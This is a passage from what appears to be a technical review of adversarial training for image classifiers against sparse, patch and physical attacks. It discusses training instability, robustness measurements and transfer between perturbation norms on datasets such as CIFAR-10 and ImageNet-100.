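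Zhong and colleagues then compared which pixels the two attacks change. They counted the pixels in which a one-step perturbation and an sAA perturbation differ, and divided by the budget. The result is 2 if the perturbations share no pixels, and nearly all the values they plot are between 1.75 and 2. Two random choices of 20 pixels out of 1,024 would give 1.98 on average. They conclude that one-step training fails because the one-step attack chooses the wrong pixels.

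The interpolation test supports this conclusion better than the location comparison. A picture may have many sets of 20 pixels that fool the network, and sAA stops at the first one it finds, so two good attacks could easily pick different pixels. Zhong and colleagues also made the location comparison on networks from 20-step training, which had not collapsed. A more direct test would be to keep the one-step attack's pixels and search thoroughly for the best colours. If the attack still failed, the choice of pixels would be the cause.

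A larger training budget helped 20-step training a great deal but made one-step training less stable. In the table, clean accuracy falls from 77.5% to 32.5% as the budget grows from 20 to 120 pixels.

### Why the gradients jump

Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the loss. Adversarial training minimizes $L_\epsilon(\theta)$, the maximum of the loss over all permitted perturbations, and a maximum can have sharp corners even when each function inside it is smooth. Suppose a network has one parameter $\theta$ and an attacker has only two perturbations, which give losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$. The attacker picks the larger, so the loss under attack is $1+|\theta|$. Its gradient is −1 when $\theta$ is below zero and +1 when it is above. Near zero, a tiny change in $\theta$ can therefore switch the worst perturbation and reverse the direction of the training step.

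To bound the size of such jumps, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst perturbations for the parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Under some smoothness assumptions about the network, Zhong and colleagues prove that

$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\leq\; A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4C.$$

$C$ limits how fast the network's outputs change with the parameters. $A$ limits how fast the gradients of those outputs change with the parameters, and $B$ limits how fast they change with the input. The first term goes to zero as $\theta_1$ approaches $\theta_2$, but the second may not, because the worst perturbation may switch to completely different pixels. The further apart two perturbations can be, the larger the jump the bound permits.

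This is only an upper bound, and it is loose. With no attacker, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both zero and the bound still permits a jump of $4C$, although the gradient of an ordinary loss is continuous under the same assumptions. Only the second term differs between kinds of attack, so it is the useful part.

Zhong and colleagues calculate the largest possible $\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$ at typical training budgets. In the l1 norm, they give 720 for a budget of 120 pixels (360 values), 24 for an l1 budget of 24, 1 for an l2 budget of 0.5, and 192.8 for an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The figures for the l1 and l2 budgets are too small. Two l1 perturbations of size 24 that change different values are 48 apart. Two l2 perturbations of size 0.5 can differ by a vector of Euclidean length 1, and if that difference is spread evenly over 3,072 values, its l1 norm is √3,072, or 55.4. The next table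 lists the corrected distances and those for a budget of one pixel.

| Norm used to measure the distance | 120 pixels | 1 pixel | l1, 24 | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 720 | 6 | 48 | 55.4 | 192.8 |
| l2 | 26.8 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 1 | 3.5 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

The 120-pixel budget still allows the greatest distance in the first two rows, so the corrections don't overturn the argument there. But in the l-infinity norm, the l0 distance only equals the l1 and l2 distances, whereas Zhong and colleagues claim it is significantly larger in every norm.

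Zhong and colleagues also measured the roughness of the loss directly. They used the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, which give the curvature in the most curved directions. These eigenvalues were larger for l0 training than for l1, l2 or l-infinity training, even when the l0 attack could change only one pixel, and they grew with the number of pixels the attack could change. When the researchers shifted the parameters slightly along the two most curved directions, the loss rose to around 60 in one-pixel training but stayed between about 0.65 and 0.8 in l2 training.

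Another measurement compares the training gradient from a one-step attack with the gradient from a long attack. The average distance between them was 15.8 for one-pixel attacks, at least 17,000 times as large as for the other three norms, where it was between 0.00036 and 0.00091. One-step training against sparse attacks therefore moves the parameters in a very different direction from training against a strong attack.

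The one-pixel results only partly support the theory. With one pixel, the greatest possible distance between two perturbations is smaller than in l1 or l-infinity training, by either of the first two rows of the table, yet the measured loss is far rougher. Distance therefore cannot fully explain the roughness. A network may react more strongly to one pixel turning from black to white than to a faint change everywhere, which would make $B$ larger for sparse changes.

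The comparison also isn't quite fair to l0 training. Zhong and colleagues used plain one-step sAT for l0, and only the l0 networks in their comparison had collapsed. For l1 they used Fast-EG-l1, which was designed to avoid collapse, and for l-infinity they used GradAlign, which explicitly keeps gradients similar across the budget. Some of the roughness may therefore be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. It would be better to test whether a smoother loss prevents the collapse.

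### Softer labels, a mixed loss and noise

The theory suggests two ways to smooth the loss. One is to mix in the loss on clean pictures:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The perturbation affects only the second part, so the term $B\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$ in the bound shrinks to $\alpha B\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|$, which is half as large when the weights are equal. The other way is to use soft labels, which give some probability to every class, such as 91% for "truck" and 1% for each of nine others. Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels lower the limit on how fast the loss itself can change, but the guaranteed improvement can be tiny, and is only 1% for the labels in this example.

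Their one-step method, Fast-LS-l0, combines both ideas with random noise. For every batch, it does the following:

1. It overwrites random pixels in each picture, up to twice as many as the attack may change. With a training budget of 120 pixels, this can be 240 of the 1,024.
2. It runs one step of sPGD on the noisy picture.
3. It updates the network with the sTRADES loss, using the noisy picture in place of the clean one.
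4. After an initial period, it moves each picture's label a little toward the network's current prediction. If the old label has a weight of 0.9 and the network gives "truck" a probability of 60%, a label of 100% truck becomes 96% truck.

Step 4 is self-adaptive training, which also gives less weight to pictures whose labels have become uncertain. The noise in step 1 comes from N-FGSM, adapted to sparse changes. These are the two additions that also improved 20-step sTRADES.

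Zhong and colleagues tested the parts separately. All the figures are robust accuracies under sAA at 20 pixels after one-step training on CIFAR-10:

| Training loss | No additions | Noise | Self-adaptive labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mixed clean and attacked loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| sTRADES, attack also uses the divergence | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

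In the last row, the attack is designed to change the network's prediction as much as possible instead of raising the loss on the label. This change of objective makes a big difference without the additions but none with them.

The self-adaptive labels clearly contribute most. The mixed loss does little by itself, and combining it with self-adaptive labels is only one point better than plain sAT. This doesn't fit the theory well, because in the theory the mixed loss reduces the jumps in the gradient. Not all soft labels work, either. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability throughout training, left robust accuracy at 0.0%, although the proof covers it just as well. Too much smoothing can also hurt. Averaging the network's parameters over training, another common way to smooth, lowered the accuracy of Fast-LS-l0 from 63.0% to 59.1%.

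So the experiments show that this combination prevents the collapse, but not that smoothness is the reason. The sTRADES penalty and the self-adaptive labels also both train the network toward its own predictions. Those predictions depend on the picture, so copying the label from the perturbation may reduce the training loss less.

### What one step costs in robustness

Fast-LS-l0 reaches 63.0% on CIFAR-10 after about 50 minutes of training on one graphics processor, compared with 65.5% after more than five hours for the improved 20-step sTRADES. On other datasets, the gap is wider:

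| Pictures and test budget | Fast-LS-l0: clean, robust | Time | Improved 20-step sTRADES: clean, robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 82.5%, 63.0% | 0.8 h | 82.2%, 65.5% | 5.4 h |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 65.3%, 52.2% | 1.1 h | 63.8%, 55.3% | 5.7 h |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 82.4%, 72.4% | 44 h | 82.4%, 77.8% | 360 h |
| GTSRB, 12 pixels | 97.8%, 63.2% | 7 min | 95.6%, 75.2% | 67 min |

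On GTSRB, the version that uses the divergence in its attack narrows the gap from 12 points to about 7 but takes two more minutes to train. The time saved matters most on ImageNet-100, where training takes less than two days instead of 15.

One-step training doesn't seem to have given these networks misleading gradients, and they are easier to evaluate than the original 20-step ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 67.2% under the stronger version of sPGD and 65.4% under Sparse-RS. These two very different attacks gave less similar results on the original sTRADES network. On ImageNet-100, gradient attacks are slightly stronger than random search. The strongest single attack there is σ-zero, which leaves 74.0% accuracy. It isn't part of sAA, so adding it might slightly lower the 72.4% accuracy under that ensemble.

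The same additions help 20-step sAT even more than they help sTRADES. They raise sAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.2% to 61.0%, which suggests that unstable training had been limiting it even with 20 attack steps.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on clean pictures. The original sTRADES network classifies 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with only about 82% for both improved versions. Fast-LS-l0 is 1.3 points more accurate than the original under attack but 7.3 points less accurate without one, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if an attacker has altered at least 85% of its inputs. The noise is a likely cause, because Fast-LS-l0 adds it to every picture first and the network never trains on an unaltered one. Plain sAT doesn't train on clean pictures either, so the additions should reduce its clean accuracy less. They do on CIFAR-10, where it falls by 3.7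 points compared with 7.6 for 20-step sTRADES, and on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, but not on ImageNet-100.

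## Training against patches, rows and other structured changes

A sticker on a road sign or a dead row in a display changes adjacent pixels, while the attacks described so far can change pixels anywhere in the image. Zhong and Liu extended sPGD to such structured changes and trained networks against rows and square patches. They also found that training against scattered changes only partly protects a network from a patch that changes about as many pixels. Their results cast doubt on some of the robustness figures for scattered changes too.

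### One switch for each group

Ordinary sPGD scores every pixel and overwrites the pixels with the highest scores. The version for groups scores every position where a group could go. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 picture in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, so the attack keeps 900 scores. It puts a 1 in a group mask $v$ for each of the highest-scoring positions and a 0 everywhere else. A transposed convolution (TConv) then stamps the shape of the group, $k$, onto the picture at every position marked 1 and adds up the stamps:

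$$m = \min\big(\text{TConv}(v, k),\, 1\big).$$

Suppose the attack picks two 3 × 3 patches, one of them a pixel lower and a pixel further to the right than the other. In that part of the picture, the stamps add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0\\ 1&2&2&1\\ 1&2&2&1\\ 0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both patches cover the four pixels in the middle, so each of those pixels has the value 2. The minimum turns each 2 into a 1, which gives an ordinary pixel mask $m$ with 14 pixels, compared with 18 for two patches that don't overlap.

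To update a position's score, the attack adds up the gradients of all the pixels a group placed there would cover. This sum ignores the minimum, so the four shared pixels count toward both patches, even though they would still be changed if one patch were removed. The attack updates the colours with the same sign steps as before.

Other shapes, such as a star or a letter, need only a different $k$. If $k$ is a single 1, the method is ordinary sPGD. For rows, the attack keeps one score per row and spreads it across the width of the image.

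The group l0 size, the fewest groups that cover the changed pixels, is hard to calculate when groups overlap. The attack therefore limits the number of ones in $v$, which is never smaller than the group l0 size. This keeps the attack within its budget, though the true size may be below the limit. For example, three patches, each three columns wide, that start side by side in columns 1, 2 and 4 cover six columns, which two patches could also cover. In Zhong and Liu's simulations with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches, the true size was on average more than 95% of the number of ones in $v$.

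Patch attacks need much smaller colour steps than attacks on scattered pixels. A network trained against scattered-pixel attacks kept 58.1% accuracy under an attack with one 5 × 5 patch when the attack used the step length that works well for scattered pixels. With steps one twentieth as long, accuracy was only 26.7%, so the longer steps would have made the network look more than twice as robust.

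Zhong and Liu also combined a shape with a limit on how much each pixel value may change, which produces a faint watermark. A letter "A" of 1,747 pixels lowered the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet-100 network from 83.0% to 2.0%, with no value changed by more than 8/255. A circle of 208 pixels lowered it to 44.2% at the same limit, and to 8.8% when values could change by up to 64/255. An attacker therefore doesn't need strong colours if the shape is large enough.

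### Scattered training against shapes

The next table gives robust accuracy under sAA, with Sparse-RS adapted to the same shapes. The networks were trained with sTRADES on CIFAR-10 and with sAT on ImageNet-100.

| Pictures and attack | Pixels changed | Undefended | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the tested shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 1.0% | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3 × 3 patches | up to 18 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
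| CIFAR-10, one 5 × 5 patch | 25 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 5.2% | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10 × 10 patches | up to 200 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100, one 14 × 14 patch | 196 | – | 14.6% | 39.6% |

The CIFAR-10 row figures come from the strongest single attack, so the figures for the full ensemble could be slightly lower. The published figures for the undefended ImageNet-100 network under the 14 × 14 patch can't be right, because they include 1.7%, and accuracy on 500 pictures is always a multiple of 0.2%. The figures mostly match those for CIFAR-10 under the 5 × 5 patch, so someone probably copied them by mistake.

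Training on scattered pixels helps a good deal on CIFAR-10 and against rows. It helps very little against patches on ImageNet-100, where it gains six percentage points over no defence for two 10 × 10 patches. Training on the tested shape is better than training on scattered pixels in every case, by 11 to 29 points.

These gaps may be slightly too large. Zhong and Liu tuned the patch attack's settings on the CIFAR-10 network trained on scattered pixels, and the result was very sensitive to those settings. Tuning the attack on a patch-trained network might lower that network's score too.

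As with scattered pixels, training with a larger budget helps against patches, with either more patches or larger ones. Training with more 3 × 3 patches gave 72.3% against two such patches, and training with larger patches that covered about as many pixels gave 67.9%.

The shape-trained networks have a clean accuracy of 87.9% to 89.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the 89.8% of the network trained on scattered pixels. On ImageNet-100, they reach 80.0% to 81.6%, a little below the undefended network's 83.0%. Training on scattered pixels seemed to improve clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, but there is no such gain with rows or patches.

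### Patches as a test of scattered-pixel robustness

Zhong and Liu take the gaps to show that adversarially trained networks are not robust to types of perturbation they haven't seen in training. But the attack in scattered training could also have chosen the pixels of a patch. On CIFAR-10, it could change any 120 pixels, enough to cover any row or patch in the table. The network's vulnerability to patches therefore shows that training did not make it robust to every perturbation the attack was allowed to use.

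The same reasoning shows that some of the scores for scattered pixels are too high, since two 3 × 3 patches fit within a budget of 20 pixels. The sTRADES network has an accuracy of 61.7% at that budget but only 46.7% under the patches. (The clean accuracy is the same in both tests, so this is almost certainly the same network.) Its true accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, and sAA overstated it by at least 15 points.

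On ImageNet-100, the error is much larger. The sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy under sAA with 200 scattered pixels, but only 10.0% under two 10 × 10 patches, which together change at most 200 pixels. So the network is not usefully robust to 200-pixel attacks.

The CIFAR-10 ranking could still be right, because 46.7% is well above the best l1-trained network's 16.9%. On ImageNet-100, sAT's lead over other defences is in doubt. An l1-trained network in the conference version of the study had 18.6% accuracy under sPGD, higher than the sAT network's 10.0% under patches. Patches might also lower the l1-trained network's accuracy, so it is unknown which of the two is more robust.

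The more restricted attack probably does better because it has far fewer places to search. There are about 400,000 ways to place two 3 × 3 patches on a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pixels. The training attack probably misses solid blocks because it has so many pixel combinations to search. If it picked its 120 pixels at random, they would fill a complete 3 × 3 block in about three pictures per million. sPGD doesn't pick at random, but nothing in it favours neighbouring pixels.

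Gradients are also more useful for finding patches than for finding scattered pixels. Random search was far stronger than sPGD against the sTRADES network when the pixels were scattered, but with two 3 × 3 patches the same network keeps 65.5% accuracy under random search and only 46.9% under sPGD. sAA could be improved simply by adding patch attacks that stay within the pixel budget, since every successful patch attack also counts as a successful scattered attack.

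Zhong and Liu don't report the reverse test, in which a patch-trained network is attacked with scattered pixel changes. The true accuracy of the network trained on 3 × 3 patches can't exceed 72.3% at 20 pixels, and it could be far lower, since patch training doesn't cover most scattered changes.

### Patches that move during training

A network trained against patches can fail even against a patch of the same size if it appears somewhere else. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained networks on 8 × 8 pixel patches, which cover 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 or GTSRB picture. They kept the patches out of the central 10 × 10 pixels to avoid hiding the object. They trained one network only on patches in a fixed position. On GTSRB, it classified 97.0% of pictures correctly with an adversarial patch in that position and 14.4% with the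 patch in random positions.

Their attack improves the patch's colours by sign steps and can move the patch after each step. The full version tries shifting the patch two pixels in each of four directions and takes the shift that raises the loss most. A version that needs less compute tries a single random direction. Half of each training batch consists of clean pictures. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and under the full attack, which used up to 1,000 steps and 33 random starts in testing.

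| Patches in training | CIFAR-10: clean, attacked | GTSRB: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3%, 0.0% | 97.3%, 1.2% |
| Random colours, random position | 90.9%, 0.1% | 98.0%, 20.1% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 89.9%, 14.9% | 97.9%, 6.1% |
| Adversarial, random position | 90.9%, 36.7% | 97.9%, 83.6% |
| Adversarial, moves in a random direction | 91.3%, 37.2% | 97.6%, 89.6% |
| Adversarial, moves in the best direction | 91.2%, 54.9% | 97.3%, 89.4% |

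Training on patches with random colours helps little, so the gain comes from the attack and not just from covering part of the picture. Letting the patch move also seems to help, especially on CIFAR-10, but trying four directions takes five forward passes per step instead of one, and the extra computation might explain the gain. Rao and colleagues checked this by giving every training attack 50 forward passes. On CIFAR-10, random positions without movement then gave the best accuracy, 64.3% compared with 43.5% for the full search, so a longer attack on the colours can help more than a search for the best position. On GTSRB, moving in a random direction was still better than not moving, by 89.6% to 80.0%.

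None of the patch-trained networks lost more than half a point of clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched pictures are so far from clean ones that training on them doesn't interfere with clean accuracy. The clean pictures in each batch and the protected centre probably help as well.

The accuracies under attack are likely too high. The CIFAR-10 network trained on patches in random positions kept 83.3% accuracy against such patches when the attack ran for 25 steps, as in training, but only 42.8% when it ran for 1,000. Zhong and Liu also used this attack, which comes from Rao and colleagues, on their own networks. It left the network trained with 5 × 5 patches at 73.1%, while sPGD left it at 56.0%. But on the ImageNet-100 network trained on scattered pixels, Rao and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy further than sAA did, to 10.2% with a single 14 × 14 patch, compared with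 14.6%.

All these attacks compute a new patch for each image. An attacker who prints a sticker would rather use a universal patch, which works on any image. Rao and colleagues computed universal patches on separate CIFAR-10 images, with one chosen class as the target. These patches reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 25.2%, but the network trained with the full search kept 90.9%, almost its clean accuracy. Patch training may therefore protect much better against printed stickers than the figures in the table suggest.

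### Eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training on rectangles protects against attacks that other researchers designed for physical objects. One attack uses eyeglass frames printed with an adversarial pattern to fool face recognition. Another uses stickers on stop signs to make a classifier mistake the signs for different ones.

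The training attack slides a grey rectangle over the picture to find the position where it raises the loss most, then runs PGD on the colours inside the rectangle. A faster version tries only a few positions where the gradient is large. The rectangle covers about 10% of the picture for faces and about 5% for traffic signs. The eyeglass frames cover 6.5% of a face picture and have a different shape.

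Wu and colleagues compared training on rectangles with l-infinity adversarial training and with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. Under the stronger sticker attacks on stop signs, the best l-infinity network had an accuracy below 50%, and smoothing reached just over 60%. The network trained on rectangles stayed above 90%, or about 85% with the faster search. It also classified every clean stop sign correctly, although its accuracy on all clean traffic signs fell from 98.7% to about 95%.

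On faces, the most robust l-infinity network had an accuracy below 70% on clean images and below 40% under strong eyeglass attacks. The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. The rectangle-trained network was clearly more robust than either, and it also withstood adversarial patches that covered up to 20% of the face picture, twice the area of the rectangles used in training.

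Wu and colleagues also tested the l-infinity networks on dense attacks and found that the training had worked against these. One face network kept 69.4% accuracy under a 20-step l-infinity attack of 8/255, which reduced the undefended network to 0%. This ruled out a general lack of robustness as the reason the l-infinity networks had failed.

Robustness to rectangles therefore carries over to at least these other solid shapes. The eyeglass attack is easier to resist than a movable patch in one respect, because the frames always sit in the same place and the attacker can only choose their colours. The stop-sign test has only 40 pictures, all of the same class, so each picture accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the result.

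Wu and colleagues added the glasses and stickers to images digitally, without printing or photographing them. They argue that their results are a lower bound on robustness to real attacks, because a printed pattern also has to work from different angles. This requirement plausibly makes the pattern less effective, but changes in light and angle can also make the images harder to classify, and a stronger digital attack might lower the measured robustness. Neither this study nor Rao and colleagues' tested the patch-trained networks against dense attacks in its main experiments.

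*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) also includes training against the rectangle attack, and reports 87.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% on TinyImageNet, a set of smaller ImageNet pictures. These figures are not comparable with the others because open-set experiments hold back some classes as unknown, which leaves the network fewer to distinguish.

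Real stains and stickers need not be rectangles, and a newer attack works out the shape as it runs. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) starts with a penalty on every changed pixel and lowers it next to pixels that have already changed, so that the changes grow into connected areas. It then adjusts only the colours inside those areas. The attack fooled an ordinary ImageNet network on every picture, changing 1,629 pixels on average. Against a network trained on l2 perturbations, it succeeded on 98.5% of pictures but changed an average of 14,246 pixels.

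Sadiku and colleagues' attack had to change almost nine times as many pixels on the l2-trained network, so dense training seems to have made the attack considerably harder. They conclude that robust models struggle to defend against it, but a high success rate is not surprising for an attack with no fixed budget. They also suggest using their perturbations in adversarial training, but they don't try it.

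## How models trained for one attack fare against another

Two sets of tests on CIFAR-10 cover most combinations of training attack and test attack. Zhong and Liu used sAA, with a budget of 20 pixels, to attack ten networks that other groups had trained on l-infinity, l2 or l1 perturbations. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the usual l1, l2 and l-infinity budgets on 20 networks, two of them trained on sparse perturbations. They took the networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and from the groups that had trained them.

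The table gives robust accuracy, with the number of networks in brackets. Blank cells are combinations that neither group measured.

| Trained against | 20 pixels | l1, 12 | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% (1) | | | |
| l-infinity | 5.3–6.7% (4) | 4.7–16.5% (11) | 58.4–71.1% (11) | 51.0–67.8% (11) |
| l2 | 4.9–14.1% (4) | 26.2–43.1% (4) | 70.3–77.1% (4) | 29.6–44.1% (4) |
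| l1 | 16.8–16.9% (2) | 52.0% (1) | 62.2% (1) | 35.5% (1) |
| 120 pixels, sAT | 36.2% (1) | 0.0% (1) | 0.9% (1) | 0.0% (1) |
| 120 pixels, sTRADES | 61.7% (1) | 0.2% (1) | 7.4% (1) | 0.0% (1) |
| Rows or patches | | | | |

The 20-pixel column comes from Zhong and Liu, who used all 10,000 test pictures. The other three come from Scionis and colleagues, who used 1,000, so those figures have a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Most rows combine different networks from the two studies, but the sparse-trained networks are almost certainly the same in both, because Scionis and colleagues took theirs from Zhong's group and list the same training budget of 120 pixels. The ranges leave out one l-infinity network, by Stutz and colleagues, which scored 0.0% under all three dense and l1 attacks, including the kind it was trained for.

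### What a low score can mean

A network trained on one attack might score 6% under another for several reasons. The training may have given it no protection against the second attack, in which case an undefended network would score about the same. The training may have made the network more vulnerable to it, in which case an undefended network would score higher. Or the second attack may be so strong at its budget that even a network trained against it would score low.

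Two more measurements separate these cases: the accuracy of an undefended network, $A_0$, and that of a specialist trained for the test attack, $A_s$. If the network in question scores $A$, the share of the specialist's gain that it achieves is

$$T = \frac{A - A_0}{A_s - A_0}.$$

$T$ is 1 for full transfer, 0 for no transfer, and negative if training did harm. If $A_s$ is hardly larger than $A_0$, the budget is too large for a meaningful comparison.

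When an attack reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, the results can't show whether training against a different attack made a network more vulnerable, because accuracy can't go any lower. This is the case in the 20-pixel column. Testing for such harm requires budgets small enough that the undefended network still classifies many pictures correctly, or a measure with no floor, such as the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

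### From dense training to sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu attacked the same ten networks at three budgets. The second column gives each network's design and the technique that distinguishes its training. A WideResNet-28-10 is much larger than the two 18-layer designs.

| Trained against | Technique and network | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
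| l-infinity | Generated data, PreActResNet-18 | 87.4% | 23.2% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| l-infinity | Proxy distributions, ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| l-infinity | Decoupled divergence loss, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% | 23.7% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| l-infinity | Diffusion model, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 22.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| l2 | Helper examples, PreActResNet-18 | 90.6% | 34.5% | 16.6% | 7.2% |
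| l2 | Proxy distributions, ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 30.6% | 13.8% | 4.9% |
| l2 | Diffusion model, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.2% | 43.1% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| l2 | Data augmentation, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| l1 | l1-APGD, PreActResNet-18 | 80.7% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| l1 | Fast-EG-l1, PreActResNet-18 | 76.2% | 43.2% | 28.0% | 16.8% |

Every network in the table does better than the undefended one, so dense training gives some protection against sparse attacks. The networks achieve a larger share of the specialist's gain at 10 pixels than at 20. At 20 pixels, with sTRADES as the specialist, the l-infinity networks achieve 9% to 11% of its gain, the l2 networks 8% to 23%, and the l1 networks 27%. At 10 pixels, where the specialist has an accuracy of 71.6%, the l-infinity networks achieve 31% to 34%, the l2 networks 42% to 61%, and the l1 networks 60% to 64%.

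The order of the groups also becomes less clear at 10 pixels, where the best l2 network slightly outscores one of the l1 networks. However, that l2 network starts with higher accuracy on clean pictures. The l1 networks still lead when only the pictures that each network classifies correctly when clean are counted. By this measure, they get 57% right under the 10-pixel attack, compared with 48% for the best l2 network.

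Zhong and Liu suggest that this lead arises because the l1 norm is the tightest convex approximation to l0 and because l1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse perturbations. The lead also fits the conversion for linear classifiers, in which an l1 budget of 12 corresponds to about four pixels. A 10-pixel attack is somewhat beyond what these networks trained on, and a 20-pixel attack is far beyond it.

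The table lists two training techniques with both l-infinity and l2 versions on the same network design. Training with l2 is clearly better at all three budgets with the diffusion model, but with proxy distributions it is better at 10 pixels (30.6% against 25.0%) and worse at 20 (4.9% against 6.7%). So the choice between the two dense norms matters less for sparse robustness than the group averages suggest, and a ranking at one budget can reverse at another.

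On CIFAR-100, the pattern at 10 pixels is similar, but all the scores are lower. The undefended network scores 0.1%, four l-infinity networks score 6.1% to 11.6%, two l1 networks score 17.3% and 18.5%, and sTRADES scores 50.2%. These l1 networks were trained with a budget of 6, half the usual.

All these scores are upper bounds. sAA missed many successful patch attacks on the sTRADES network, and Zhong and Liu didn't try patches on the dense-trained networks, so both $A$ and $A_s$ may be too high. If the specialist's accuracy at 20 pixels were 46.7%, the upper bound from the patch attacks, the l1 networks' share would be 36% instead of 27%.

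### From sparse training to dense attacks

Zhong and Liu tested sAT and sTRADES only against sparse attacks, so the scores against dense attacks come from Scionis and colleagues. Under the l-infinity attack, neither network classified any of the 1,000 pictures correctly. Under the l1 attack, sAT got none right and sTRADES got two. Under the l2 attack, sAT got nine right and sTRADES got 74.

These figures are more reliable than the sparse ones, because Scionis and colleagues also ran their own ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, and its results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's in all six cases. A score near zero also can't overstate robustness by much. The misleading gradients that protect these networks from white-box sparse attacks evidently don't stop dense ones.

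At the usual budgets, training on sparse perturbations gives almost no protection against dense ones. It is harder to tell whether the training makes a network more vulnerable to them, because Scionis and colleagues tested no undefended network, and the score of 0.0% under the l-infinity attack could occur with or without such harm. The 7.4% under the l2 attack suggests a small benefit if an undefended network would score about 0% at this budget, as such networks usually do. That benefit would be about a tenth of what l2 training achieves.

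The same study ranks the networks by an area score, which has no such floor. The score is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. It equals the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, with images that are already misclassified counted as zero. A score twice as high therefore means that the smallest successful perturbations are twice as large on average.

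| Trained against | l0 (channels) | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (11 networks) | 23.5–41.2 | 22.2–31.6 | 48.5–60.5 | 62.5–87.7 |
| l2 (4 networks) | 35.8–50.1 | 46.4–64.1 | 63.7–82.0 | 43.2–54.5 |
| l1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| Sparse, ordinary training | 56.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10.3 |
| Sparse, TRADES | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| l-infinity, by Stutz and colleagues | 8.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

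By this measure, the average l-infinity perturbation needed to fool the sparse TRADES network is about a fifth as large as for the weakest of the eleven l-infinity networks, but about ten times as large as for the network by Stutz and colleagues. The sparse-trained networks are therefore far from the most fragile in the study. If an undefended network scored close to Stutz and colleagues' network, sparse training would have helped a little against dense attacks. Running the same minimum-norm attacks on an undefended PreActResNet-18 would test this.

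### Why sparse robustness doesn't carry over to l1

The sTRADES network resists the l1 attack on only 0.2% of the pictures. This is the most surprising result, since people often call both l1 attacks and few-pixel attacks sparse. A linear classifier that resisted 20-pixel attacks on nearly half the pictures would resist the l1 attack on about as many, because an l1 budget of 12 corresponds to far fewer than 20 pixels.

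So the network must be far from linear. One possibility is that training on overwritten pixels teaches it to limit how much any single pixel can matter. Suppose that each of the 3,072 values in a picture can move the network's score by at most 1, and that it reaches this limit once it has changed by 0.03. The four attacks then have the following effects:

| Attack | Values it can change by at least 0.03 | Shift in the score |
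|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 60 | 60 |
| l2, 0.5 | 277 | 277 |
| l1, 12 | 400 | 400 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 3,072 | 3,072 |

If the correct class leads by 100, the network withstands the 20-pixel attack and fails under the other three. The example ranks the attacks in the same order as the sTRADES network's real scores, which are 61.7%, 7.4%, 0.2% and 0.0%. The truncated classifiers of Delgosha and colleagues have a similar weakness because they discard extreme values but not small shifts spread over the whole input. The example is only an illustration, but one could check it by gradually changing single pixels of the trained network's input and recording how soon its output stops responding.

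The successful l1 perturbations would also give another test of sparse robustness, because any that changes 20 pixels or fewer is a successful 20-pixel attack that sAA may have missed. Most of them probably change many more pixels, as in the example.

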